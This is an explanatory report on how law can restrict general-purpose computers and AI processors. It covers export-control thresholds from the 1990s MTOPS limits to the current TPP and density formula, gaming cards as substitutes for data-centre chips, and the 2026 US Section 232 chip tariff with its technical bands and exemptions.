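# Legal limits on general-purpose computers: tariffs, export controls, licensing and design rules for processors

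## What a general-purpose computer is and where the law can reach it

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program, within the limits of its speed and memory. Laptops, phones, games consoles and data-centre servers are all examples. For most of computing's history, governments regulated what people did with these machines, through laws on fraud, copying and hacking, and mostly left the machines themselves alone. Artificial intelligence has changed that. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the fastest AI processors to China, and in January 2026 it put a tariff on some of them. Researchers and campaigners have proposed going further, with registers of chips and caps on how much computing power anyone may hold without supervision. How far such laws could extend, including whether they could cover ordinary personal computers, depends first on what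 these machines are and who makes them.

### One machine, every program

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of it. Computer scientists call this property universality. Modern computers put the idea into practice by storing programs in memory, as they do data. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next. Each instruction is a small step, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from one place to another or jumping elsewhere in the program if a result is zero. A spreadsheet, a game and a program for copying films are different sequences of the same basic steps.

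It is hard to build a ban on one kind of program into a general-purpose computer, because all programs use the same basic operations. Removing addition, for example, would also disable spreadsheets. The machine could instead inspect each program before running it, but a programmer can rewrite, encrypt or translate a program in endless ways without changing what it does. Turing also proved that no general method can tell, for every program, even whether it will finish. Checking programs against a list of forbidden ones therefore catches only the versions somebody has already identified. The machine could run only programs on an approved list, but this would block everything that nobody has approved yet.

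Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, built a political argument on this fact in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk to a hackers' congress in Berlin, and reworked it in the essay "Lockdown" (2012). Doctorow says legislators have a sensible rule of thumb for judging what a regulation will damage. Nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to bank robbers, because a wheel is too simple and general to alter in that way, but legislators can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow argues that, for the purposes of regulation, a computer is much closer to the wheel, although to non-specialists it looks like the car, with spreadsheets and games as removable features.

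A maker required to supply a computer that runs everything except one kind of program delivers an ordinary computer with extra software that detects and blocks that kind of program. Doctorow describes the result as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The owner would remove the extra software if that were easy, so the maker has to hide or protect it, and Doctorow predicts that all attempts to control PCs will "converge on rootkits", programs that conceal themselves deep inside an operating system. In the best-known case, Sony put hidden rootkit installers on six million audio CDs to stop people copying the songs. Doctorow also draws on the wider history of copyright, in which a seller who encrypts a film must hide the key inside the player program, then stop users from finding it and from telling others how they did so. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 led to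 laws against these acts, but copying still got easier.

Legal scholars had made the counterargument before Doctorow spoke. In *Cyberspace Sovereignty*, Wu (1997) conceded that a state cannot perfectly control online content, but argued that it can deter most users by making forbidden material harder to reach, and that changing hardware and software is often the best way to do so. The law professor Derek Bambauer (2012) made a similar case from the record of internet censorship. Tools for getting round the filters in authoritarian countries existed, but few people used them because they could draw the attention of the authorities and were a chore to install and update. The governments only needed to keep most people away from the material.

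The reply is right that a leaky rule can change the behaviour of a population. Such a rule does much less about a determined minority, and when the forbidden thing is a file, one member of that minority can supply everybody else. The reply also doesn't answer Doctorow's complaint about the means, since Bambauer himself says filtering works partly because users fear surveillance. It is strongest for things that people cannot copy, such as chips.

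### CPUs, GPUs and AI chips

The central processing unit (CPU) runs most of a computer's programs. It has relatively few powerful cores, each of which works through its instructions more or less in order, and it handles programs with many decisions well. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. Both are programmable, but they run different kinds of programs fast.

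Engineers developed GPUs to draw pictures. To show a turning object, the chip multiplies the coordinates of every corner by the same small table of numbers and adds up the products. It can do this for each corner independently. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, need the same kind of arithmetic. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and sums the results. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 16.8 million multiplications for a single pass, none of which depends on another. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of computing power, or "compute", is FLOPs per second for a chip and total FLOPs for a job. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in earnest around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim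 and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to that step.

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models, usually for sale to data centres. Many AI chips are descended from GPUs. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that designers put more calculations side by side, speed up access to memory, and use shorter, less precise numbers, which AI tolerates and which need fewer transistors. The report put the advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, and equated a thousandfold gain with 26 years of historical CPU improvement.

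A consumer GPU, the graphics card in a gaming PC, does the same arithmetic as an AI chip, generally with less memory and slower connections to other chips. Since there is no natural boundary between a gaming machine and an AI machine, regulators set one using performance scores, which can produce odd results. For example, CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that US export rules aimed at AI chips also covered some CPUs.

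Small AI models run on a single chip, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips wired together. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days, according to *Why Does AI Need a GPU?* in the newsletter The AI Engineer. One H100 would have needed about 2,400 years to do the same arithmetic, and could not have held the model's 405 billion weights in its memory. The chips split the work and constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips do.

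The H100 has since become a unit for measuring computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks computing, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier. That total covers research, training and serving around a billion users. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less computing capacity, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A limit on large clusters can therefore stop someone from making a frontier model, but it does little to stop them from running a copy already in circulation.

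### Few makers, billions of owners

The supply chain starts with very few companies. Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI compute that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*; the others were Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. These companies design chips and pay others, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC held 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and Samsung came next with 5.9% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a different count that gave TSMC 75% in the third quarter. These manufacturing shares cover chips of every kind. TSMC also makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and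 it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Ownership of AI chips is far more concentrated than ownership of ordinary computers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world stock at a little more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A government that wants to watch AI chips can start with a few dozen companies, but watching all computers would mean dealing with nearly every household, because ordinary computers have billions of owners.

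### Five places to intervene

The law can discourage purchases by raising prices, as a tobacco duty does while leaving cigarettes legal. Since 15 January 2026 American importers have owed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) presents the tariff as a national-security measure. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered, and reports exemptions for chips used in American data centres, research and consumer products.

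The law can apply at the border. An export licence for AI chips works much like the permit that many countries require before an owner can send a valuable old painting abroad.

A third place the law can reach is the design of the product. Carmakers, for example, have to fit seat belts whether or not the buyer wants them. A design mandate for computers would require makers to build a restriction or a reporting function into every device. The US telecoms regulator came close to this when, as Doctorow recalls, it asked for comment on whether all radios whose frequencies depend on software should be inside locked-down computers.

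Car registration lets the police connect a vehicle with its owner through the number plate, without limiting where the owner drives. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. Finally, the law can limit quantity. Anyone may fill a can with petrol, but fire codes restrict how much a household may store. An ownership cap would limit compute in the same way.

Of these, only the design mandate conflicts directly with universality. A tariff, an export licence, a register or a cap can regulate a computer by its speed and leave the owner free to run any program on it. Such measures are blunt, because a limit on fast chips affects a weather forecaster and an AI developer alike. Lawmakers can exempt approved uses, but then somebody has to find out which programs the buyer actually runs, so enforcing the exemption raises Doctorow's problem again.

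### Limits that manufacturers set

Many computers already come with restrictions that no law requires. Some phones install programs only from the manufacturer's own app store. Nintendo's 3DS console checked its built-in software for alterations and disabled itself if it found any. Doctorow wrote that human-rights activists worried about PC start-up software that accepts only operating systems with an approved digital signature. The legal scholar Lessig argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that a system's code regulates its users, alongside the law.

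A phone lock ordered by the government differs legally from one chosen by the maker, though the owner may experience both the same way. A buyer who dislikes one maker's lock can look for another maker, and commits no offence by owning an unlocked machine. A government limit covers every seller, and courts and police enforce it. It must also satisfy the constitution and, where they exist, right-to-compute laws, which require the government to justify its restrictions.

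The two kinds of limit support each other. Laws that followed the 1996 treaty forbid people to break some makers' locks, and a company that can change a device remotely can do so on a government's order. Jonathan Zittrain's 2008 book *The Future of the Internet* examined such "tethered appliances". The casebook site H2O pairs them with perfect enforcement, where a rule is built into a system's architecture and enforced automatically, which may be very useful or far too heavy-handed. Locked phones are good evidence that a lock can work on a mass-market product and that people will buy it. They are weaker evidence that a universal mandate would work, since people who want an open machine can still buy one and have less reason to attack the locked ones.

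### Why people want limits on AI hardware, and why others fear them

Supporters of limits argue that hardware is easier to control than algorithms and finished models, which are files and spread easily. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that chips are easier to govern because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a physical object, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues add that regulators should act early because rules on use alone would come too late. A model that can help design a pathogen or a computer virus may do harm far from the machine it runs on, and thieves can take copies that no regulator will trace. Other supporters have different aims. US export controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, and a government could also ration compute to change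 the pace of AI progress everywhere.

The fears concern privacy and power, and Heim and colleagues share many of them. Monitoring compute can expose personal and commercial secrets. Officials or companies that decide who gets computing power can favour their friends, and an authoritarian government can use the same controls to entrench itself. The limits may also fail to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, so a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Both groups of researchers advise governments to exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI. That exemption would become harder to maintain as algorithms improve, because smaller machines could do what once took large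 ones.

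## How rules separate restricted processors from ordinary computers

An exemption for small-scale computing needs a definition of "small". Lawmakers have usually set a score at which the restriction starts, along with a formula for calculating a machine's score from its specifications, so anyone with a data sheet can work it out. But each generation of chips scores higher, so a fixed limit meant for a few weapons laboratories can end up covering computers sold in ordinary shops. This has already happened once in the United States, with limits on supercomputers.

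### Supercomputer limits, 1992 to 2006

In the 1990s US officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, traces the licensing threshold from 1992, when any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. By 1994 the threshold was 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the later argument concerned the third tier, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. In 1997 Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before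 sending the third tier any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

Within two years the 2,000 MTOPS level covered desktop computers. *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (1999), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of a coalition of computer makers, put Apple's 450 MHz Power Mac G4 at 2,775 MTOPS and an IBM Aptiva personal computer at 2,130. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how Apple advertised the result. A civilian buyer in China could still get a G4 if no department objected, so "ban" is a little strong. In July 1999 President Clinton proposed raising the level to 6,500, but the 1997 law made him wait six months. Hoydysh pointed out that the industry introduced products on a three-month cycle, and that sales of tanks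 and rockets needed only a 30-day review.

The limits then rose five times in under three years, as McLoughlin and Fergusson and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, record. These are the levels, in MTOPS, above which a sale to the third tier needed a licence:

| Date of announcement or rule | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
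| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

From 195 to 190,000 in ten years is nearly a thousandfold increase, or roughly a doubling every year.

Officials based these numbers largely on the market. In August 2000 manufacturers expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the administration chose 28,000. The 2002 figure matched a popular server configuration with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. The administration raised the limits because it thought the machines had become too common to control, though it accepted that some uses in the range it was releasing were militarily significant. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony on GAO's behalf to a Senate committee, noted that engineers had designed the Joint Strike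 Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

Buyers could also get around the limit by wiring small computers together. GAO found that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, said people worldwide had the skill to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it because the owner had to schedule hundreds of jobs without a vendor's software.

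By 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and the measure was becoming unreliable. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the problem. It was published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export rules. MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips did in bulk for sound and video, and so overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the rate by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised chips in the most prized supercomputers, and by 0.3 for everything else. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops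 and an ordinary cluster at 2.5.

While making the change, the bureau found outdated thresholds in the rules. A section on licence processing still used a figure of 500 MTOPS, which officials had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. An anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the Intel 386, a chip from 1985. The bureau kept that threshold and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

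### The formula for AI chips

Short numbers, which the bureau had thrown out of the score in 2006, are what AI mostly runs on. So when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips for China, officials needed another score. Its present form is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, and then by the bit length of the input numbers. An H100 does 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. It does twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

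The formula also uses "dense" rates, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros in the data. Many chips can skip zeros, and advertisements often double the stated speed to reflect this. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card, at 988 trillion AI operations a second, which is the rate for 4-bit numbers with zeros skipped. The dense rate is 494 trillion, so the TPP is 494 × 4, or 1,976.

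Since 2023 the rules have also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to combine. The table shows both measures, calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
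| H100 (data centre) | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | 838 at 8 bits | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D (gaming, for China) | 588.4 at 8 bits | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 |
| H20 (data centre, for China) | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 5070 (gaming, mid-range) | 494 at 4 bits | 1,976 | 263 | 7.5 |

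The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry for these chips. A data-centre chip now falls into the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A middle class below that, for which exporters may be able to use a quicker notification procedure, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The January 2026 tariff also sorts chips by TPP.

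The type of arithmetic a rule measures matters as much as the threshold it sets. An RTX 4090 performs about 1.3 teraflops on 64-bit numbers. The 2006 formula multiplies this by a weight of 0.3, giving a score of 0.39, about half the supercomputer threshold at the time. Under the AI formula, the same card exceeds the threshold of 4,800.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The RTX 5070, a gaming card that cost $549 at launch, is outside the most restricted class, even though it exceeds that class's thresholds of 1,600 for TPP and 5.92 for density. This is because, below a TPP of 4,800, the limits cover only chips "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or above need permission for export to China, but they can qualify for a special exception at the bureau's discretion.

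This test does more than any number to separate AI chips from ordinary computers, but it is also the weakest part of the rule. It depends on what the manufacturer intended and advertised, while the buyer cares about what the chip can do. Nvidia's driver licence forbids the use of many gaming cards in data centres, which helps show that Nvidia doesn't sell them for that purpose, but a buyer can ignore a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security was evidently dissatisfied with its own wording, because in the 2023 rule it asked the public how to define such chips more specifically. A domestic law that used the same numerical limits without this test would cover gaming PCs from the start.

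### Chips made to fit under the line

Chip designers adapt some products to the rules. CSET's analysis of the controls lists six Nvidia products for the Chinese market with connections or computing cores disabled: the A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a high score and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the link speed on the A800 and H800 to 400 gigabytes a second and left their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. A year later the bureau dropped the link-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia's next designs were each just below one of the new thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, where the middle class starts at 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, where it starts at 1,600. For gamers, Nvidia disabled about a ninth of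 the RTX 4090's cores to make the 4090D, and in 2025 it sold an RTX 5090D with a TPP of about 4,750.

It would be unfair to call the 4090D evasion, since its TPP of 4,707 is below the government's limit of 4,800. The H20 better illustrates a gap in the formula. TPP does not include memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for running finished models. In 2025 the US government for a time required a licence for the H20 anyway.

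### How ordinary CPUs crossed

The restriction applies to any chip with a high enough score, and designers of central processors (CPUs) have been adding units that multiply whole tables of numbers at once, so that customers can run AI models without a separate accelerator. Among more than 900 AI chips, CSET found that three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to fall into the middle class. Nobody seems to have meant to restrict CPUs. CSET points out that the bureau left them off its list of intended chips, yet named them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time.

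Scoring a CPU takes some judgement because CPU data sheets rarely give the rate the formula needs. CSET calculated it by multiplying the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, but the choice of clock speed can determine whether a chip exceeds the 2,400 threshold. Intel's 64-core Xeon 8592+ can do 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle. Its TPP is 1,992 at its guaranteed speed of 1.9 GHz and 3,041 at 2.9 GHz, the boosted speed it can hold on all cores. CSET used the boosted speed and asked the bureau to issue guidance.

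The bureau tells chip factories to examine closely any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in most AI chips. Few CPUs use such memory, so factories can rarely rely on this warning sign for CPUs. CSET expected American designers to respond by disabling the new units for Chinese customers. Intel had done something similar for its own reasons in 2021, when it turned off a set of instructions in a desktop CPU, first in software and later by physically fusing it off.

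### Gaming cards as substitutes

How much the exemption for gaming cards matters depends partly on whether the cards are useful for serious AI work. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by the think tank IAPS, is the most thorough study of this question. IAPS reported that Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards with more memory and new casings for data centres, and it simulated how many cards a determined Chinese buyer could collect by 2035.

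In the baseline scenario, the buyer imports cards legally and keeps the effort modest enough not to provoke tighter rules. In the massive-investment scenario, the buyer spends heavily and still has broad access to the market. IAPS considered this scenario implausible and used it as an upper bound. In the improved-enforcement scenario, the buyer has less access and relies partly on smugglers. IAPS concluded that a well-resourced effort could assemble hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about a factor of three.

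High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Their advantage is smaller in practice. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. At a third of the speed and a tenth of the price, gaming cards are still cheaper for the same amount of training, before counting the extra electricity, cabling and engineers. The stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It would not be enough to keep up with the most advanced models, and would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

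Gaming cards now look like a weaker route to the frontier than they did in 2024. GPT-5 became the leading model and has since been overtaken. The RTX 5090 has replaced the 4090, but a million of them would have the peak arithmetic of only about 420,000 H100s, a quarter of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the US government also began to consider sales to China of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, case by case, which gives Chinese developers less reason to use gaming cards. The cards are still a risk if the worry is a model of GPT-4's size in the wrong hands, because they have improved and the compute needed for such a model has not gone up.

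IAPS nonetheless advised the bureau to keep the data-centre test for now, because it knew of no purely technical definition that chip designers could not get around.

### When an ordinary gaming card reaches the limit

Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the best gaming card, was already above the 4,800 threshold when it went on sale in October 2022, the month of the first rule. When an ordinary card will reach the threshold depends heavily on the growth rate. The mid-range RTX 5070, launched in March 2025, would have to improve 2.43-fold. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 5,285 to 6,704 in two and a quarter years, or about 11% a year. At that rate, the RTX 5070's successors would reach 4,800 in eight and a half years, in the autumn of 2033.

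Personal computer performance once grew faster, rising 27% a year from the G4's 2,775 MTOPS in 1999 to about 9,000, the middle of the range for new desktops, in 2004. At that rate, the crossing would come in late 2028. But the RTX 5070 scores only 6% more than the RTX 4070 of two years earlier, and at that rate the crossing would come after 2050. Nvidia also has reasons to go slowly. According to IAPS, it has limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and GPU makers in general have an incentive to steer business customers towards more expensive products. So 2033 is a fair central guess, with a wide margin on either side.

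Limits on the total compute of a training run become outdated faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model estimated to pass 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030.

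### Keeping a limit current

One remedy is to index the limit to the market. When limits were measured in MTOPS, Sandia, another weapons laboratory, suggested that the government check every six months which processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one such chip's performance. Other experts wanted to license only machines fast enough for the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest computers. Either method would probably have exempted the Power Mac. A US official objected to GAO that an index based on sales had no basis in national security. Whether that objection is a good one depends on the limit's purpose. A moving limit suits a government that wants to keep a rival some years behind, but it makes little sense for keeping a dangerous model out of circulation. The index would allow more computing power each year, while the amount needed to build that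 model doesn't rise with the market and, if anything, falls as algorithms improve.

Periodic review leaves the decision to officials' judgment. In 1999 the White House promised a review every six months, according to the Arms Control Association, and by early 2001 Congress had cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60, according to an archived Commerce Department page, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. The reviews kept the threshold up to date but did less to establish whether it was right. The law required the president to address every military use of the computers he proposed to release, and GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of 172. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) makes much the same criticism of the change of formula. With manufacturers losing sales every week, officials had good information about which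 computers would soon be on sale but little about how foreign militaries would use them.

Regulators could instead set limits on the combined computing power of a cluster rather than on single chips. This suits how developers train large models, which is on many chips at once, and it would not restrict someone with one very good gaming card. Parts of US law already work this way. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, require an applicant for a licence to export AI chips to add up the TPP of every chip in the order. The 2022 rules, as quoted by KPMG (2022), also define a supercomputer as a system with 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 1,900 RTX 5090s would meet that definition. By comparison, one recent proposal would impose a cap of 16 H100-equivalents,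 or about 38 RTX 5090s.

Cluster limits also become outdated. Only a year after writing the supercomputer definition, the bureau asked whether the definition would increasingly cover commercial data centres. In the same document, it suggested exempting chips that cannot join a large cluster. Up to 256 accelerators could communicate with each other at full speed, but their connection to anything outside the group would run at no more than one gigabyte a second, and each chip would use a tamper-proof key to check that its neighbours belonged to the group. Small and medium training jobs would still work. The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

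Without such a lock in the hardware, a limit on clusters is hard to apply at the point of sale. GAO noted that under a proposal to rate each computer by the most powerful configuration its buyer could later upgrade it to, buyers could still link several machines after delivery without the government knowing. A shop that sells one card at a time cannot tell which customers are building clusters, so somebody would have to track who already owns what.

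## How a tariff, tax or permit on processors works

The government collects a tariff once, at the border, from an importer who has to declare the shipment's contents anyway, so it needs no record of who already owns processors. The 25% American tariff of 15 January 2026 works this way, but its rate depends on what the buyer plans to do with the chip.

### One server at the border

Suppose a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are H100s with larger and faster memory, is being shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Texas. The President can tax it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The Commerce Department first investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and if it finds that they do, the President may "adjust" those imports. Commerce has 270 days to report, and the President then has 90 days to decide, according to the law firm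 Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). Nobody has to show that foreign sellers closed their markets or injured an American industry, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

The Commerce Department began investigating chips in April 2025 and reported on 22 December. The President's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on the department's findings that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors and fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires.

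The tariff applies only to goods under three customs codes: 8471.50 for computer processing units, 8471.80 for other computer units, and 8473.30 for parts and accessories. The Texas server would normally come under the first, and a circuit board carrying the same chips under the third. The customs specialist Gastelum (2026) points out in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* that bare integrated circuits have a separate heading, which the tariff doesn't cover. An American factory can therefore import unmounted processors and put them on boards itself without paying the tariff. But everyone who imports goods under the three codes has to declare whether the tariff applies, so far more products need a declaration than are taxed.

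Within those codes, the duty depends on a chip's TPP score and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory. A product is dutiable if it contains a chip in either of two bands:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

Very few chips meet either description. The figures below come from the manufacturers' published specifications.

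| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 1,792 | No |

The H100 matches the H200 in arithmetic speed but is not covered because its memory is slower. The B200 is more than twice as fast as either, and is not covered because the bands have upper limits. As manufacturers move to faster chips, fewer new products fall inside a band, whereas the old supercomputer limits, which had only a floor, covered more of them. As gaming cards get faster, one would be covered only if its arithmetic speed and memory speed both fell within a band at the same time.

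### Seven ways not to pay

An importer can bring in even an H200 free of duty by declaring one of seven uses within the United States: large data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector. CBP's filing guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), gives each use a number. Consumer electronics includes gaming, personal computing and workstations. Research includes any systematic study aimed at greater knowledge, as well as the design of prototypes. A startup can have annual revenue of up to $1 billion, according to Mondaq (2026).

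The data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is enough for more than 60,000 H200s. An established firm with revenue of $2 billion that wants three H200 servers to run finished models for its staff has no obvious exemption, unless it can describe the work as research. White & Case consider the tariff unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country. That seems to be the intention, but the definitions don't guarantee it. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses.

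To claim an exemption, the importer files the shipment under the matching tariff heading. Heading 9903.79.01 is for dutiable goods, 9903.79.02 is for goods outside the technical bands, and 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 are for the seven exempt uses. A specification sheet can prove that a chip is outside the bands. Proving how it will be used is harder, and White & Case found no instructions for doing so. Under older rules of this kind, such as those for farm machinery, importers must keep documents showing the actual use. Gastelum recommends a statement signed by the person who decides the use, dated before the shipment enters and specific to that shipment. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) also advises companies to keep exempt and non-exempt purchases separate.

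All of this evidence describes planned use, but a general-purpose machine can switch from research to answering customers' questions without any visible change. The January guidance sets no minimum period of exempt use and no procedure for checking which programs the owner runs. Customs can ask for documents and penalise false statements, which is probably enough to keep large companies honest.

The importer also can't get the money back by exporting the server later. American law normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are re-exported, a practice called drawback, but the proclamation rules it out for this tariff. This matters much more for chips on their way to China than for a buyer in Texas.

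### Why chips for China pass through the United States

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that 25% would go to the United States. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on articles exported from a state, which is an obstacle to the most obvious way of collecting this money, a charge on the export. The Supreme Court applies the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because the charge was 0.125% of the cargo's value and did not depend on the port services the exporter used. The export-control statute also forbids the government from charging fees for licence applications.

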